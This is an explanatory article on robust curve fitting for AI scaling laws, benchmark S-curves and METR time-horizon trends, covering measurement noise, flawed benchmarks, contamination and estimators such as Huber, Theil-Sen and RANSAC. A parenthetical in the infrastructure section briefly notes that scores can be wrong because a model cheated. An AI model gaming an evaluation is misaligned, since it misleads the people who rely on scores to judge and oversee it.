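# Robust fitting of noisy AI evaluation and scaling curves

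## What curves are being fitted, and what are noise and outliers?

Robust curve fitting is a branch of statistics for fitting curves to data when some of the points may be badly wrong. It matters for AI because most quantitative forecasts of capability are made by fitting a curve to measurements of existing models and extending it to models that don't exist yet, such as those from a larger training run or a later year. These curves are fitted to few points, since large models are expensive to train and test. Some of the points are also bad, because training runs go wrong, benchmarks contain mislabelled questions, and evaluators sometimes give a model worse tools than it needs. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) describes the goal as a fit close to the one the data would have given without the outliers.

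### Four kinds of curve

The scaling law relates a language model's loss to its size and its training data. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, proposed the form that most later work uses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

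N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues equate it with the entropy of natural text, meaning the part of language that nobody could predict. The other two terms are the loss added by a finite model and by finite training. Each shrinks as a power law. If α = 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in parameters halves the model-size term.

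Training compute C, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is roughly 6ND. With compute as the only variable, the formula reduces to L = E + A/C^α, and a plot of log(L − E) against log C is a straight line if E is correct. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that an error in the floor E can distort the estimated exponent α.

Benchmark accuracy needs a different shape, because it has a bottom and a top. The common choice is a logistic curve in log compute:

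Q(C) = c + (m − c) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

Here c is the score from guessing, m is the ceiling, s sets the steepness, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-curve of this kind to pass rates and reports that it was much more stable than a power law. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) estimates the guessing score c by training ten tiny models and averaging their scores. It also allows the ceiling m to be below 100%, because popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabelled items.

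Some papers fit other S-shaped curves instead of the logistic. Krajewski and colleagues prefer −log Q = A/C^α, with Q rescaled so that random guessing scores zero. Plotted against log compute, this is an asymmetric S that rises quickly from the bottom and approaches the top slowly. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) adds a flat section at the bottom, so accuracy can stay constant until an emergence point and then rise.

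Trends over time put the date on the horizontal axis. The best-known example comes from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, and its vertical axis is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks, estimated times for the rest, and ran each model about eight times per task. For each model they then fitted a logistic curve of success against the log of human time. The time at which that curve crosses 50% is the model's horizon h, and the trend is a straight line through the logs:

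log h = a + b × (release date)

The doubling time is log 2 divided by b. For models from 2019 to early 2025 it was 207 days, though the paper already noted that progress since 2024 might be faster. Each point on this chart comes from an earlier curve fit, so errors in that fit carry over into the trend.

The vertical axis can also show an index that pools many benchmarks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites evidence that such an index is roughly linear in log compute even where scores on the individual benchmarks follow S-curves. If so, a straight line is a reasonable guess for the index plotted against date, as long as compute keeps growing exponentially.

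An elicitation curve holds the model fixed and varies the effort that goes into drawing out its ability, such as attempts, tokens of reasoning or tooling. The simplest case is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. According to *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), earlier studies found

−log(pass@k) ≈ u/k^v

For example, with the invented values u = 1.2 and v = 0.5, the success rate is 30% with one attempt, 74% with 16 and 89% with 100. Krajewski and colleagues found that on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, the exponent grows with training compute, so extra attempts close the gap to a perfect score faster for bigger models.

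### Signal, noise and gross error

One measurement model covers all four:

y_i = f(x_i) + e_i + o_i

Each measured value y_i (a loss, a score, the log of a horizon) is the true curve's value f(x_i) plus noise e_i and a gross error o_i. Noise affects every point and is usually modest. For example, when METR (2026) re-measured 14 models for its Time Horizon 1.1 update, with a revised set of tasks and new evaluation software, each horizon moved somewhat, but most of the new values fell inside the old error bars. The gross error is zero for most points and large for a few, which are the outliers.

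She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, study this model for linear f and point out that it has more unknowns than data points, because each point has its own o_i and the curve has parameters too. An analyst could set every o_i equal to y_i and treat the whole dataset as errors. The problem becomes solvable if we assume that the errors are sparse, meaning that only a few o_i are nonzero. She and Owen quote an old estimate that routine datasets contain about 1 to 10% outliers, or more. At that rate, a chart of a dozen frontier models, like the one Kwa and colleagues had, would contain about one outlier or none, and the forecaster wouldn't know which.

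The standard fitting method, least squares, takes no account of o_i at all. It picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the measured value minus the value of the fitted curve at that point. Squaring means that a residual ten times as large counts a hundred times as much, so one distant point can outweigh a crowd of near ones. Fitting a constant by least squares gives the ordinary mean, and Rousseeuw and Hubert use that case to show the damage. Their five measurements of a length average 6.29. Slip a decimal point in one of them, so that 6.31 becomes 63.1, and the mean jumps to 17.65, which is nowhere near any of the five. The median of the spoiled data is still 6.28. (Robust losses, which give large residuals less weight than squaring does, carry some of the median's resistance over to curves.)

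### Where a bad point sits

A vertical outlier has an ordinary x-value but a wrong y-value, as a mid-sized model might after a botched training run. It does limited harm to the fit because it has good data points on both sides, and it is fairly easy to spot.

Leverage points are more dangerous because they lie far out on the horizontal axis, where they have a strong effect on the slope. If such a point lies on the true curve, it is a good leverage point and makes the fit more precise. If it lies off the curve, it can tilt the whole fit towards itself, and its own residual may then look unremarkable. Rousseeuw and Hubert illustrate this with a cluster of 47 stars, plotted by temperature and brightness. Most of the stars follow a rising line, but four giant stars far off to one side give the least-squares line a negative slope. The giants then have no larger residuals than some of the ordinary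 stars, so checking only the residuals would miss them.

In AI forecasting, the largest run and the newest model are leverage points because they lie at the end of the x-axis, and they are often the hardest to measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then the newest point on its chart, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results provided little evidence for an upper bound on its ability.

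Some errors run in one direction only, so collecting more data doesn't average them away, and they can shift a conclusion without any single point looking strange. Hoffmann and colleagues found such an error in the 2020 scaling study by Kaplan and colleagues. Training normally lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) gradually over the planned length of the run. The 2020 study used a single planned length and took losses from partway through. A model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends there, so these readings overstated the loss of shorter runs and made training on less data look less effective than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues think this contributed to the older advice to use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the data when compute increases tenfold. In their own fits, the two grow about equally, roughly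 threefold each.

Bad points can also be consecutive. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws from 485 published models, using training checkpoints as well as final results. They could often predict final loss, provided they discarded roughly the first 10% of checkpoints. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* likewise excludes about the first 1,500 GPU hours from most of its fits. Consecutive bad points are harder to detect than a lone outlier because each one is consistent with its neighbours, and a flexible curve will fit them all.

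Errors that all the points share are a milder version of this problem. Every model on METR's chart is tested on the same tasks, so a set that happens to be easy raises all the horizons together. This moves the line up without changing its slope much, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon.

### An outlier is always relative to a curve

A residual is a distance from a fitted curve, so changing the curve changes which points look wrong. Suppose seven models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, have scores that fall exactly on a logistic curve between 25% and 95%: 26, 28, 38, 60, 82, 92 and 94%. The best straight line through these scores misses the third and fifth by nearly nine percentage points and predicts an impossible 114% for the next model. Someone who trusted the line might discard the third and fifth scores as outliers.

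In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, the runs below about 10^21 FLOP had larger residuals, and the robust loss in effect treated them as outliers. They also saw a slight curvature in the data that a pure power law can't reproduce, so the small runs may well have been sound measurements of a curve with a somewhat different shape.

METR's chart may have a similar problem in the horizon estimates that its trend line is fitted to. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed horizons for 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the log of human time. Difficulty turned out to be nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear in log time elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model crossing the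 flat range could show a large jump in horizon after a modest improvement and look like an outlier from the trend.

Zhao advises looking at the pattern of the residuals as well as their size. Noise scatters on both sides of the curve. A run of positive residuals followed by a run of negative ones suggests that the formula is wrong or that something changed partway along. Even a real outlier may not be a mistake. The giant stars, for example, were correct observations of a different kind of star.

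### Why small errors matter

These problems matter a lot because forecasters want the curve's value beyond the range of the data, often far beyond it. They would matter much less for values between measurements. In one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues used runs of up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP to project the best model size at 5.76 × 10^23, about 190 times as much compute. Kwa and colleagues extended a trend that had reached 110 minutes to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. That requires about six and a half more doublings, which take 3.7 years at 207 days each. At the ends of the paper's 95% interval for the doubling time, 166 and 240 days, they take 3.0 or 4.3 years, so an uncertainty of about a fifth in the slope puts about 16 months between the two forecasts.

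Errors in scaling laws also grow with the distance extrapolated. Choshen and colleagues tried to predict the loss of the 175-billion-parameter OPT model from smaller OPT models, using the effect of model size from another model family. Their error was 15% starting from the 30-billion-parameter model, 25% from the 13-billion model, and 37% from the 8.7-billion model.

An analyst can check an extrapolation directly by holding some measurements out of the fit and then predicting them. Krajewski and colleagues fitted accuracy on runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error of about two percentage points. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) held out one model and predicted a benchmark score of 0.3837, against a measured 0.3865. These are good results, but the extrapolations are much shorter than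 those the forecasts above require. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula in the same way and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

Held-out points are scarce, so most papers also report a bootstrap. The analyst randomly resamples the existing data, usually with replacement, refits the curve, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results indicates how much the estimate depends on which measurements were included. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times, resampling task families, then tasks, then individual runs, to get the interval of 166 to 240 days. But every refit draws on the same measurements and uses the same formula, so a one-sided error or a wrongly shaped curve affects all of them.

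## How noisy are AI measurements, and where do outliers come from?

A point counts as an outlier only if ordinary noise can't explain its distance from the curve, so an analyst has to know how large the noise is. One part of it follows from the number of test questions alone. If a model has probability p of answering a randomly chosen question correctly, its score on n questions has a standard error, or typical chance deviation, of

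SE(p) = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 0.5, the standard error is 5 percentage points for 100 questions and 2.2 points for 500. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. A comparison of two models is noisier, because both scores are uncertain. HumanEval has only 164 questions. Wang (2025) calculates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that two models scoring near 50% on it would have to differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

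Wang divides this error into data noise, which comes from the choice of benchmark questions, and prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently on different attempts. Asking each question many times and averaging the results reduces only the prediction noise. Comparing two models question by question removes much of the data noise, because the same questions tend to be hard for similar models. With both methods, a gap of 2 to 4 points on HumanEval is enough to tell two models apart.

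Data noise is easy to overlook in a fitted curve, because much of the error that models share by taking the same test doesn't appear as scatter. Wang makes this point about training curves, which plot a model's score during training. Every measurement on such a curve uses the same questions, so its wiggles show only prediction noise. An analyst who estimates the noise from the residuals will therefore be overconfident about the model's ability beyond that benchmark.

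Grading also adds noise. Many evaluations use a second language model to judge open-ended answers, and the score depends on which judge the evaluator picks and how the prompt is worded. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) finds that the usual standard errors, which ignore both choices, are 53 to 70% too small in two applications, so the real uncertainty was roughly two to three times the reported one. More data widens this gap, because the reported interval narrows while the error due to the judge does not shrink.

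### Transforms make the noise uneven

Forecasters often transform scores so that they can fit a straight line. The logit, log(p/(1 − p)), straightens a logistic curve that runs from 0 to 100%. It also stretches the noise by its own slope, which is 1/(p(1 − p)):

SE(logit p) ≈ SE(p)/(p(1 − p)) = 1/√(n p(1 − p))

For n = 100, the standard error on the logit scale is 0.20 at p = 0.5 and 0.71 at p = 0.02. On the original scale, it is larger at p = 0.5 (5 percentage points) than at p = 0.02 (1.4 points).

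A residual of 0.6 on the logit scale is therefore three standard errors for a middling model but less than one for a very weak model, so no single cutoff in logits identifies outliers well for both. An unweighted line fit also gives the weak model's score far too much weight, since weighting by precision would give it about a thirteenth of the middling model's weight.

The approximation fails when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. A model with a true success rate of 2% has a 13% chance of getting none of 100 questions right, and the logit of zero is minus infinity. The noise is also lopsided, since one fewer correct answer than expected lowers the logit by 0.70, while one more raises it by 0.42. Fitting the logistic curve directly to the counts of right and wrong answers avoids these problems.

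Scaling-law fits have the same problem with the largest models. On a plot of log(L − E), where E is the loss floor, a standard error of SE(L) in the loss L becomes roughly SE(L)/(L − E). A standard error of 0.01 is 2% of the distance to the floor for a model 0.5 above it, and 20% for a model 0.05 above it. The largest models are closest to the floor, so their log values are the noisiest, and these points also have the most leverage on the fit.

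### Variation from training

Training also adds noise. Two runs with identical code and settings can still differ in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Apart from two bad runs, accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but models that differed only in seed agreed at most moderately on which option to choose for individual questions.

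Training a frontier model ten times to measure the variation between seeds is too expensive, so Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested whether the variation between checkpoints saved during a single run could stand in for it. Over the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged over 1.7 percentage points. They also trained 20 models of that size, ten with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs (R² of 0.82 for starting parameters and 0.86 for data order).

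They therefore define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the last n checkpoint scores divided by their mean. Signal is the largest gap between any two models trained with similar compute, again divided by the mean score:

noise = SD(m_1, …, m_n)/m̄

signal = max |m_j − m_k|/m̄

The full study covers 30 benchmarks and 465 models, though 120 of those are checkpoints from just four training runs. One experiment tested whether small models trained on 25 different datasets rank the datasets in the same order as larger models do. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this agreement well, but their ratio correlated well with the share of dataset pairs that the small models ranked in the same order as the larger ones (R = 0.79).

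In the other experiment, Heineman and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 190 million to 3.2 billion parameters and predicted the benchmark scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. Prediction errors were larger on benchmarks where the big model's score fluctuated more over its last 30 checkpoints (R = 0.65, so noise accounts for about 43% of the variation in error). Some of that correlation may be an artefact, because both quantities are divided by the big model's score, which inflates both on benchmarks with low scores.

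Their interpretation is still sensible, because a forecast that lands within 1% of a score that varies by 2% was partly lucky. Several benchmarks had prediction errors of around 2 to 3% but quite different noise levels, and an error that small is better evidence for the scaling law when the noise is low.

Heineman and colleagues then tried three ways to improve the measurements. The most effective was to replace accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. This gives partial credit to a model that is nearly right. Scaling-law error fell on 73% of the benchmarks, and the error for the average over all 30 fell from 2.3% to 0.4%. On MBPP, a coding benchmark, it fell from 23.6% to 1.0%. Error rose on some others, including from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Forecasting how many problems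 a model will solve also requires converting bits per byte back into accuracy, which introduces its own errors.

Averaging the last few checkpoints, instead of using only the final one, reduced the scaling-law error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. The error roughly halved on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 7.5% to 3.9%, but rose on HumanEval from 7.7% to 8.9%. The remaining method was to drop noisy parts of a benchmark, and keeping only the 16 subjects of MMLU (a large multi-subject exam) with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised the share of correctly ordered pairs by 2.6 percentage points. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios, so some of a benchmark's apparent noise may come from errors in its questions.

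### Causes of gross errors

Some training runs fail. The two bad runs in the PolyPythias set were both 410-million-parameter models, and they were the only ones with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. Van der Wal and colleagues flagged runs more than two standard deviations from the mean of their ten seeds. This rule can miss failures because bad runs inflate the standard deviation. If two of the ten runs are equally bad, neither can be more than two standard deviations from the mean, however bad they are. The loss spikes are therefore useful as separate evidence that the two runs failed.

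Dirty training data can cause worse failures. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) describes four runs that differed only in seed, two of which diverged. It counts a run as diverged if the loss stays more than 0.5 nats per token (a unit of prediction error) above its previous minimum for at least 600 consecutive steps. On clean data, none of 20 seeds diverged at any model size tested. Well-known scaling data also contain outliers, including five among the Chinchilla runs.

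A good model can get a bad score because of a faulty harness, the software that sends the model questions and collects its answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, considers bugs and instability at API providers (companies that host models for others to query) the biggest source of evaluation errors (*Why benchmarking is hard*). The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch tested the open model GLM-4.6 through 15 providers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the model scored around 80% through some providers and below 40% through others. The faults included cut-off or empty replies and token limits lower than advertised. On SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, one model's score ranged from about 55 to 72% depending on the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and manages its attempts.

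Hardware matters as well. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure settings can move coding scores by several points, sometimes by more than the gap between the top models. The developers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, responded in version 4.0 by running tasks with plenty of spare time, processing power and memory, then choosing limits that didn't affect the results. Timeouts and errors fell. (Scores can also be wrong because the model cheated or because the evaluators didn't draw out its full ability.)

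Faulty questions are another source of error. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from real bug fixes in open-source Python projects, and a model passes a problem if its code passes hidden tests. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

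They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that the problem description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description leaves out. The 138 were far from a random sample, so 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems are all sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, are flawed.

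The audit also found signs that models had been trained on the test problems. The original bug fixes are public, and the models that OpenAI tested, including one each from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled from the project's release notes a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't clearly ask for. One error therefore lowered scores on this benchmark while another raised them, and nobody knows the net effect for any given model.

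### Isolated and shared faults

For curve fitting, the number of points that a fault affects matters more than its cause.

| Fault | Usual effect on measured ability | Points affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diverged training run | Too low | One |
| Cut-off replies from an API provider | Too low | Models tested through that provider |
| Too little time or memory for the task | Too low | All models tested with those limits |
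| Wrong answer key or over-strict test | Too low, most of all for strong models | All |
| Test that passes incomplete work | Too high | All |
| Training on test questions | Too high | Models trained after the material became public |

An isolated fault leaves its point out of line with the neighbours, so the analyst has a chance of spotting it and can repeat the measurement. A shared fault violates the assumption that gross errors are sparse. In the simplest case it adds the same amount b to every measurement:

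y_i = f(x_i) + b + e_i

Suppose a fault adds the same amount b to every measurement of a curve f. If the formula has a free constant term, the fit returns f + b instead of f, and every residual is the same as it would have been without the fault. A robust loss can't help, because it gives less weight to points with large residuals and the fault doesn't create any. The median has the same weakness. If someone measures a length five times with a ruler that is 10% too short, the median is as wrong as the mean.

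Flawed questions usually change the shape of the curve as well as its height. Suppose the grader rejects every correct answer on a share q of the questions, and that these questions are otherwise no harder than the rest. A model that should score s then scores (1 − q)s. With q = 16%, a model that should score 20% loses about 3 points, and one that should score 90% loses about 14. The scores still lie on a smooth curve, but it levels off at 84%, and a forecaster could easily mistake that ceiling for a limit on the models. On the logit scale, the distance between these two models shrinks by about a quarter, so the fitted trend is too shallow. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose slowly in its final months, which is consistent with this effect, though the remaining problems may also have been harder.

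FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, had a larger fault of this kind. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350. These included 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest set. If each of those 19 errors made the recorded answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the old Tier 4. Claude Fable 5, the leading model at the time of the correction, scored 88% on the new version.

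Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that all scores rose and that the ranking of models stayed similar. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found the same pattern in Terminal-Bench 2.0, where 28 of 89 tasks had defects. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points. The rank correlation between old and new scores was still 0.958, so a sensible ranking is poor evidence that a benchmark is sound.

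A correction can also make progress appear to accelerate suddenly, because a chart that shows old-version scores for early models and new-version scores for later ones will have a step in the middle. To avoid this, the analyst has to rescore the early models or leave them out.

Dividing scores by 1 − q doesn't reliably correct for flawed questions, because they don't always reject correct answers. After its first audit, OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of them have tests so thin that an incomplete fix can pass. The best pass rate had already reached 80.3%, so if the 30% estimate is right, the best model passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

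Training on test questions is even harder to correct, because it can change a trend's slope. A model trained before a bug fix became public can't have seen it, but later models may have, so the newest scores can be inflated the most, which looks just like faster progress. To detect this, an analyst needs evidence from outside the curve, such as an audit of the questions or scores on a private test that no model has seen.

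## How do robust losses limit the pull of an outlier?

How far a single bad point can move a curve depends on the fitting criterion. M-estimation, which Huber introduced in 1964, replaces the square in least squares with another function ρ and picks the curve that minimises

Σ ρ(r_i/σ̂)

Here r_i is the residual of point i and σ̂ estimates the size of the ordinary noise. *Robust Linear Regression* (Yu, Yao and Bai, 2014) reviews the main choices of ρ and compares them by how many bad points they tolerate and how much precision they lose on clean data. Scaling-law papers often leave out σ̂ and state their thresholds in units of the residual, as the formulas below do.

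### Influence and breakdown

The derivative of the loss, ψ(r) = ρ′(r), measures how hard a point pulls on the curve. The best-fitting line y = a + bx is one where the pulls balance:

Σ ψ(r_i) = 0 and Σ ψ(r_i) x_i = 0

The first equation sets the height of the line and the second sets its slope. The second equation multiplies each point's pull by x, so a point far out on the horizontal axis affects the slope more.

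Five losses cover most of what forecasters use:

- Squared: ρ(r) = r²/2, so ψ(r) = r. The pull grows without limit.
- Absolute: ρ(r) = |r|, so ψ(r) = ±1. Every point pulls equally hard, whatever its distance. The resulting fit is the line of least absolute deviations. (Quantile regression is a lopsided version of this loss.)
- Huber: ρ(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) beyond that. The pull is r up to the threshold δ and stays at ±δ from there on.
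- Soft-L1: ρ(r) = δ²(√(1 + (r/δ)²) − 1), so ψ(r) = r/√(1 + (r/δ)²). This is a smooth version of Huber, and its pull approaches ±δ gradually.
- Tukey's bisquare: ρ(r) = r²/2 − r⁴/(2c²) + r⁶/(6c⁴) if |r| ≤ c, and c²/6 beyond that. The pull is r(1 − (r/c)²)², which rises, falls again and is zero from c onwards.

With δ = 1 and c = 4.685, a residual of 10 has a pull of 10 under squared loss, about 1 under the absolute, Huber and soft-L1 losses, and 0 under Tukey's. Another way to see this is through weights. A Huber fit is a least-squares fit in which each point beyond the threshold has weight δ/|r|, so a point ten thresholds away counts a tenth as much as a near one. (It is also equivalent to giving each point its own error term and penalising the total size of those terms.)

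Statisticians use two measures of a method's sensitivity. One is the influence function, which Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008) define in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* as the effect on an estimate of adding a small amount of data at a particular point. For an M-estimate, it is proportional to ψ(r), and Yu and colleagues call ψ itself the influence function. In regression, the effect on the slope also depends on x.

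An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the data that, if replaced with arbitrary values, can push the estimate beyond any bound. The mean of n points has a breakdown point of 1/n, because one bad value can move it arbitrarily far, while the median's is about one half. No sensible regression method can exceed one half, because when most of the points are bad, the method could mistake them for the good data.

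A high breakdown point rules out unlimited error, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Robust and sparse estimators for linear regression models* (2015) warns that a small share of bad points can still have a large effect on an estimator with a high breakdown point.

### Five points, one of them wrong

Suppose four models have scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, where each step in x is a tenfold increase in compute. These scores lie on the line y = 10 + 10x. A fifth model at x = 4 should score 50, but a bug in the evaluation harness cuts its score to 20.

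Least squares gives the line 16 + 4x, so the slope falls from 10 to 4. The residuals are −6, 0, 6, 12 and −12. The faulty point's residual is the same size as that of the good point next to it, so an analyst who wanted to delete the worst-fitting point could not tell from the size of the residuals which of the two to remove.

Least absolute deviations keeps the slope of 10. The true line misses only the faulty point, for a total absolute residual of 30, and any other line has a larger total. The Huber fit lies between the two. The faulty point pulls down with a force of δ, and the line tilts until the clean points have residuals large enough to balance it. For thresholds up to 12, the slope works out at exactly

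b = 10 − δ/2

With δ = 1 the slope is 9.5, and with δ = 12 it is 4, the same as the least-squares slope. Raising the threshold further makes no difference, because no residual exceeds it.

The Theil-Sen method computes the slope between every pair of points and takes the median, rather than minimising a loss over residuals. Five points make ten pairs. The six clean pairs all have a slope of 10, and the four that include the faulty point have slopes of 2.5, 0, −5 and −20, so the median is 10. The intercept is the median of y − 10x, which is also 10.

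If the faulty point is instead at x = 10, still with y = 20, the true line is at 110 there. Least absolute deviations no longer fits the true line, whose total absolute residual is now 90, but the flat line y = 20, whose total is 40. The flat line passes through the faulty point, which now has a residual of zero and looks like one of the best measurements in the set. Least squares gives a slope of 0.25, and no choice of δ gets the Huber slope above 0.3. The four contaminated pairs now have slopes of 1, 0, −1.25 and −2.9, and Theil-Sen still returns a slope of 10.

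The collapse follows from the balance equations. Under absolute loss, the faulty point pulls down with a force of 1 and a turning effect of x. To keep the fit on the true line, the four clean points must supply a net upward force of 1 and a turning effect of x to match, with no single pull larger than 1. Their largest possible turning effect is 3 + 2 − 0 = 5, from pulling up at x = 3 and x = 2 and down at x = 0. The fit therefore stays on the true line as long as the faulty point is at x = 5 or less. Beyond that, the fit moves even if the faulty score is only slightly wrong.

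Capping the pull of a residual does not protect against a leverage point, because x multiplies the pull and nothing caps x. Yu and colleagues state that every M-estimate whose ψ never decreases, including Huber's and least absolute deviations, has a breakdown point of 1/n in regression, no better than least squares. Soft-L1 belongs to the same group. A forecaster who uses a Huber loss for robustness is guarded against a bad mid-sized run but has little protection against a bad measurement of the largest run.

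Tukey's loss can reject a leverage point completely, because a residual beyond c has no pull. But its total loss can have several local minima, so the answer depends on where the search begins. With the faulty point at x = 10 and c = 15, repeated weighted least squares starting from the ordinary least-squares line settles on a slope of about −0.5 and rejects two of the clean points. It stays at a slope of 10 if it starts from the Theil-Sen line.

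Another option, the Mallows method, reduces the weight of distant points directly. It multiplies each point's pull by √(1 − h_i), where h_i is the point's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the x-values. The point at x = 10 has a leverage of 0.94, so its weight is 0.25, and with these weights least absolute deviations recovers the slope of 10. Yu and colleagues note that the method loses precision because it can't distinguish good leverage points, whose scores are correct, from bad ones. This is a serious drawback when the distant point is the largest training run.

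### Fitting the majority

Other methods look for a group of points that are consistent with each other. Hubert and colleagues argue that finding enough good points is easier than finding all the bad ones.

Least trimmed squares (LTS) picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared residuals over the best-fitting h of the n points:

Σ r²_(i), for i = 1 to h

where r²_(1) is the smallest squared residual, r²_(2) the next smallest, and so on. Keeping just over half of the points gives a breakdown point of about 50%, and keeping 75% gives about 25%. In the example with h = 4, LTS fits the four clean points perfectly and ignores the fifth, wherever it lies.

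Trying every subset is feasible with five points but not with hundreds. The usual shortcut is the concentration step, or C-step, which keeps the h points with the smallest residuals from the current fit and refits the curve to them. The step is repeated until the set stops changing. No step increases the trimmed sum, but the process can stop at a bad fit. For example, if it starts from the least-squares line with the faulty point at x = 10, the clean point at x = 3 has the largest residual, so the first step discards that point and keeps the faulty one. The slope becomes 0.32 and stays there. Starting from many random subsets makes this kind of failure much less likely.

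RANSAC (random sample consensus) repeatedly draws just enough random points to determine a curve (two for a line) and counts how many of the others fall within a set tolerance of it. It keeps the curve with the most points within tolerance, then does a final fit using only those points. In the example, six of the ten possible pairs are clean, and each gives a line through four points, while a pair containing the faulty point gives a line through only two.

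| Method | Slope, faulty point at x = 4 | Slope, faulty point at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 4 | 0.25 |
| Huber, δ = 1 | 9.5 | −0.01 |
| Least absolute deviations | 10 | 0 |
| Theil-Sen | 10 | 10 |
| Least trimmed squares, h = 4 | 10 | 10 |
| RANSAC, enough draws | 10 | 10 |

All three majority methods fail once too many points are bad. Theil-Sen needs at least half of the pairs to be clean. If a share ε of the points is bad, about (1 − ε)² of the pairs are clean. That fraction falls below one half when ε passes 29%, so two bad points out of five would be too many.

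scikit-learn's *Robust linear estimator fitting*, a demonstration from a widely used Python library, shows the limits on a harder problem. It fits a cubic to 400 points from a sine curve after corrupting every third point, either in x or in y and by a small or a large amount. RANSAC copes well with large errors in y. Theil-Sen copes with small errors in either direction but does worse than least squares once contamination passes a certain level. The Huber fit reduces the effect of the outliers without removing it.

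Formulas with more parameters are harder to fit this way because each trial subset has to be larger. A cubic needs four points, and if a third of the data is bad, only about 20% of random sets of four are clean. The Chinchilla formula has five parameters, so it needs five points. If 10% of the data is bad, 59% of random sets of five are clean, which is workable, but if 30% is bad, only 17% are clean. Theil-Sen is best suited to straight-line trends, such as the log of METR's time horizon against release date.

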